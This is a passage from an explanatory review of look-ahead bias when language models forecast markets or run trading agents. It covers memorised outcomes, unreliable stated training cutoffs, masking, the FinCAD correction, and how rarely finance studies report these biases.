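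With the headline score S alone in the regression, a one-step better score went with a 0.21 per cent higher return. The full regression also included L, a measure of the model's recall. There, a one-step better score went with a return 0.14 per cent higher where L was 0 and 0.30 per cent higher where L was 1. The difference between these effects was 0.162 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 3.64. L has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so one standard deviation more recall raises the effect by 0.162 × 0.41 = 0.067 percentage points, about 32 per cent of the 0.21 estimated with S alone.

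After the cutoff, c was no longer significant (t-statistic 1.06). This is weak evidence, although Gao and colleagues take it as confirmation. L had a standard deviation of about one millionth in 2024, so the regression had almost no variation to detect an effect from. The collapse of L is much better evidence that L measures exposure to the outcomes.

The headline score still predicted returns in 2024, with a coefficient of 0.436 and a t-statistic of 6.47. This supports Lopez-Lira and Tang's original finding and shows that recall is not the only source of the forecasts' accuracy. The coefficient is also twice the earlier 0.21, so the effect of headlines varies for reasons other than recall. Heavy press coverage could be one such reason and could explain part of the 32 per cent, because the model recalls the days that the press covered most heavily, and headlines may move prices more on those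 days anyway.

### The bias depends on the task

Gao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 106,994 earnings-call transcripts, using the model to forecast each company's investment spending two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the effect of the forecast by about 12 per cent (t-statistic 2.01). The model rarely gave a definite answer about spending in a given quarter, and 96 per cent of the L values were below 0.2.

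They conclude that the bias depends on the text, the quantity being forecast, the model and the wording of the question. A reader therefore cannot simply reduce every language model's score by 32 per cent. Each application needs its own test, which requires access to the model's word probabilities.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) includes a different check among its four tests, comparing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the months after GPT-3.5's training cutoff. Market conditions are the same for both models, but only GPT-4o could have been trained on text about those months. GPT-4o is also more capable, so either difference could explain a gap between their results.

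### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

A trading agent is a program in which a language model decides what to buy and sell. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) ran one trading agent with several language models on the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. The agent chose new portfolio weights every month in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Buying and holding the five shares returned about 25 per cent in each period. The table gives each strategy's return minus that of buying and holding, in percentage points.

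| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Momentum rule | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | 9.9 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

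Pitinf-Large is a commercial model whose knowledge is meant to end in January 2020, so both periods are out-of-sample for it. The three ordinary models lost 15 to 22 points between the periods, as expected if they had recalled 2021. But the results of simple rules that cannot recall anything changed by up to 11 points, so part of the fall may reflect the market. Each period also contains only six monthly decisions on five shares from similar companies.

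Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends testing on at least 20 shares and four periods. The paper argues that larger ordinary models do worse in the later period because they have memorised more. The two Llama models do not fit this, since the larger one had both a higher return in 2024 and a smaller fall.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, cites an audit of five trading agents whose Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower after the cutoff. A fall of this size does not by itself prove recall, because the median Sharpe ratio of the investment banks' strategies, which used no language model, fell by 73 per cent after their backtests.

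### Asking the model what it knows

Researchers sometimes ask a model for its training cutoff, or tell it to answer as if it were a past date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards work. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

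Each fact gives four multiple-choice questions:

1. The first asks for the correct value.
2. The second offers every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a guess.
3. The third has the same structure but asks for a prediction.
4. The fourth repeats the third and adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

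A model can answer some questions correctly without recalling anything. For 47 per cent of the numerical facts, the previous month's value is enough to pick the right option, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured accuracy. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so the researchers averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months. On the 1,340 facts included, guessing gives an accuracy of about 27 per cent. The table gives the results for four large models, in per cent.

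| Model | Correct answers | Chose "I know" | Correct where it chose "I do not know" | Chose "I already know", no date given | Chose "I already know", past date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 61 | 39 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 48 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 34 | 33 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 48 | 29 | 63 | 0 |

The date instruction almost eliminated GPT-5's "I already know" answers but lowered its accuracy only from 76 to 75 per cent. For example, GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, 55.51 dollars, as its prediction.

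Discarding the facts that a model marks as known does not rid a backtest of training-data leakage either. For the period that GPT-5's training covers, this filter kept 46 per cent of the facts, and the model still got 75 per cent of those right, compared with 33 per cent for later facts.

The gap between 76 and 38 in the first two columns is only approximate, because accuracy covers the 1,340 facts that count and the share of "I know" answers covers all 2,226. An "I do not know" followed by a correct guess is also not necessarily false, since partial information can make one of four options more likely. This distinction does not matter for a backtest, because partial information about the outcome also raises its score.

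### Why a stated cutoff may be wrong

A developer's stated cutoff describes the training data, not what the model can reproduce. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. The model still chose "I know" fairly often until early 2023.

This result makes the headline study harder to interpret, because that study used the same model. L measures how strongly the model favors one direction, so in 2022 and 2023 it may partly measure unfounded confidence. Both results can still be right, because a model may retain the direction of a heavily reported price move but not the exact inflation rate for the same month.

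Jia tested 15 models from seven developers by repeatedly asking for the outcome of each month, and took the last month with noticeable recall as the real cutoff. Some of these cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats the end of a model's knowledge as a gradual decline. It uses 200 questions about each month from January 2023 to September 2026 to estimate when accuracy starts to fall and when it reaches its lower level.

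If a model's knowledge ends before its stated cutoff, the researcher loses some usable test months, but if it extends past the cutoff, the test is open to leakage. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models gave details of events after their stated cutoffs, and adds that developers often do not disclose later updates to a model.

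DeepSeek 3.2's training data may cover part of the period Benhenda used to test it. Benhenda gives the model's cutoff as July 2024 and treats July to December 2024 as out-of-sample. Qian and colleagues found no published cutoff, and their split of the facts puts the end of the model's knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as GPT-5's. If so, about half of Benhenda's out-of-sample period would be in-sample, and the model's fall of 21.8 points could understate the effect of recall.

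The tools a model uses can also leak future information. Kong and colleagues report that web searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material influenced by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Web pages can also change while keeping their original date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) guards against such leaks by releasing each headline to the agent at the minute it was published and replaying runs to check for future information. This check covers only the inputs, not what the model learned in training.

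### Hiding names and dates

One remedy is to replace company names and dates with neutral labels. Benhenda describes a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding the company could improve the forecasts, because general knowledge about the company had distracted the model from the news. A change in the score after masking therefore reflects both the loss of recall and the loss of this distraction.

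A model may also identify the company from the rest of the text. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* measures how often this happens in its masked data and preregisters a further test on news published after the models' release.

Dates affect some models as much as names do. Jia gave models the economic data of a past month and asked for investment ideas. In one version, the data carried a date 66 months away from the true one. If the false date fell in a crisis, newer models tended to predict falling markets even though the data came from another period. All six models from 2026 and four of five from 2025 showed this effect. Removing the date prevents it, but models may still recognize the period from the data.

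### Models trained only on earlier text

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each test period, using only text from before it. This removes the problem if the documents are dated correctly. But training a large model is expensive, and a long backtest needs several models.

The available models are mostly small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of models with 1 to 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model in the headline study. The smaller models' accuracy was between 25 and 30 per cent both before and after their cutoffs, which is close to guessing. A poor backtest from such a model is weak evidence of what a stronger one could forecast. Gao and colleagues mention a larger model of this kind, with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion word fragments of dated text.

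### Adjusting the output

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the model unchanged and try to subtract its recall from its answers. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice at each step. One run uses the financial data for the decision. The other uses only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out what the model recalls. The method then combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

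adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from recall

Suppose the run with data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes "buy" 73 per cent likely. The recall run gives "buy" 3 and "sell" 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the two words become equally likely. FinCAD raises α on dates when the model is unusually confident about a company without seeing any data, and sets it to zero on other dates.

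In backtests on five very large companies from 2010 to 2020, FinCAD cut Qwen2.5-14B's final portfolio value by an average of 45 per cent and Phi-4-14B's by 19 per cent. In backtests on 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, it left Phi-4's portfolios unchanged and slightly changed two of Qwen's five.

The cut does not show that FinCAD removed only recall. Without the correction, Qwen's portfolios ended below buying and holding for all five shares, whereas a model that made full use of remembered prices would be expected to beat it. Part of what the correction removed may have been general optimism about famous companies, although it is designed to leave such beliefs unchanged. Part of the method was also set using the model's confidence on dates after the cutoff, which may partly explain why the changes in 2025 were small.

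Li, Wang and Ma also checked whether models rank in the same order in a backtest from 2010 to 2020 as they do in 2025. They ran 11 models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and averaged the rank correlation over every possible set of seven models.

| Backtest for 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 |
| Names hidden | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.48 |
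| FinCAD | 0.85 |

Hiding names and adding instructions each made the backtest less predictive of results in 2025. FinCAD's gain is small and disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The method also needs access to the model's word scores, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Testing only after the cutoff

A test that starts after the model's real training cutoff avoids recall, but the available period is short. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years of returns to reach two standard errors above zero, and newer models will have replaced the tested one long before then.

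Studies that score thousands of headlines can measure an effect more precisely over a short test period, because each company-day adds information. The headline effect had a t-statistic of 6.47 in 2024 alone, though one year covers only one set of market conditions.

The shortage of data affects most tests of trading agents. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates. In eight of them, the longest unbroken test period was less than a year.

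### How often studies deal with these biases

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 44 (26.8 per cent) acknowledged look-ahead bias, and two mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or disappeared.

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 18 studies, which they chose to cover different designs rather than to be representative. Model recall was relevant to 16 of them. None of the 16 gave a training cutoff or an equivalent safeguard for every model and test period. Five gave partial information and 11 gave none.

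In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found much better reporting among 80 trading systems, but the result depends on when they searched for studies. The table shows how many studies reported each item.

| Item | First search (19 studies) | Later search (61 studies) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by time | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Survivorship | 1 | 47 | 48 |
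| Timing of trades | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The jump from the first column to the second may not reflect better practice. The later search used one database instead of several, and the researchers coded its studies in a single pass without the audit they gave the first group. Splitting data by time does not prevent a language model from recalling test years it read about in training, so the tests in the 50 studies that report such a split may still be partly in-sample.

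### Settings chosen on the test period

The test period influenced these results through the choice of settings as well as through recall. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem, a trading agent with several layers of memory, used the risk setting that had earned the highest return during the test. The FinMem paper reports five trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting on the test data.

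In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and five runs of each make 60 results. If the strategies were all worthless and their results independent, the best of 12 would have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.4 in a six-month test, and the best of 60 about 3.3. Runs of the same configuration usually resemble one another, so 3.3 is an upper estimate. None of the reviewed papers corrected for the number of trials, for example with the deflated Sharpe ratio.

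Researchers can also use later information when they choose assets. FinCon, another agent, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods together. The paper on CryptoTrade justifies its choice of well-known cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests cover 2023.

Live tests, which use new data as they arrive, avoid both recall and this kind of selection if the researchers fix the settings beforehand, but few report results after all costs. According to Xu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench and DeepFund both leave out transaction fees, and LiveTradeBench also leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices. The four-week cryptocurrency test with real money in 2026 included trading costs but was far too short to measure skill.
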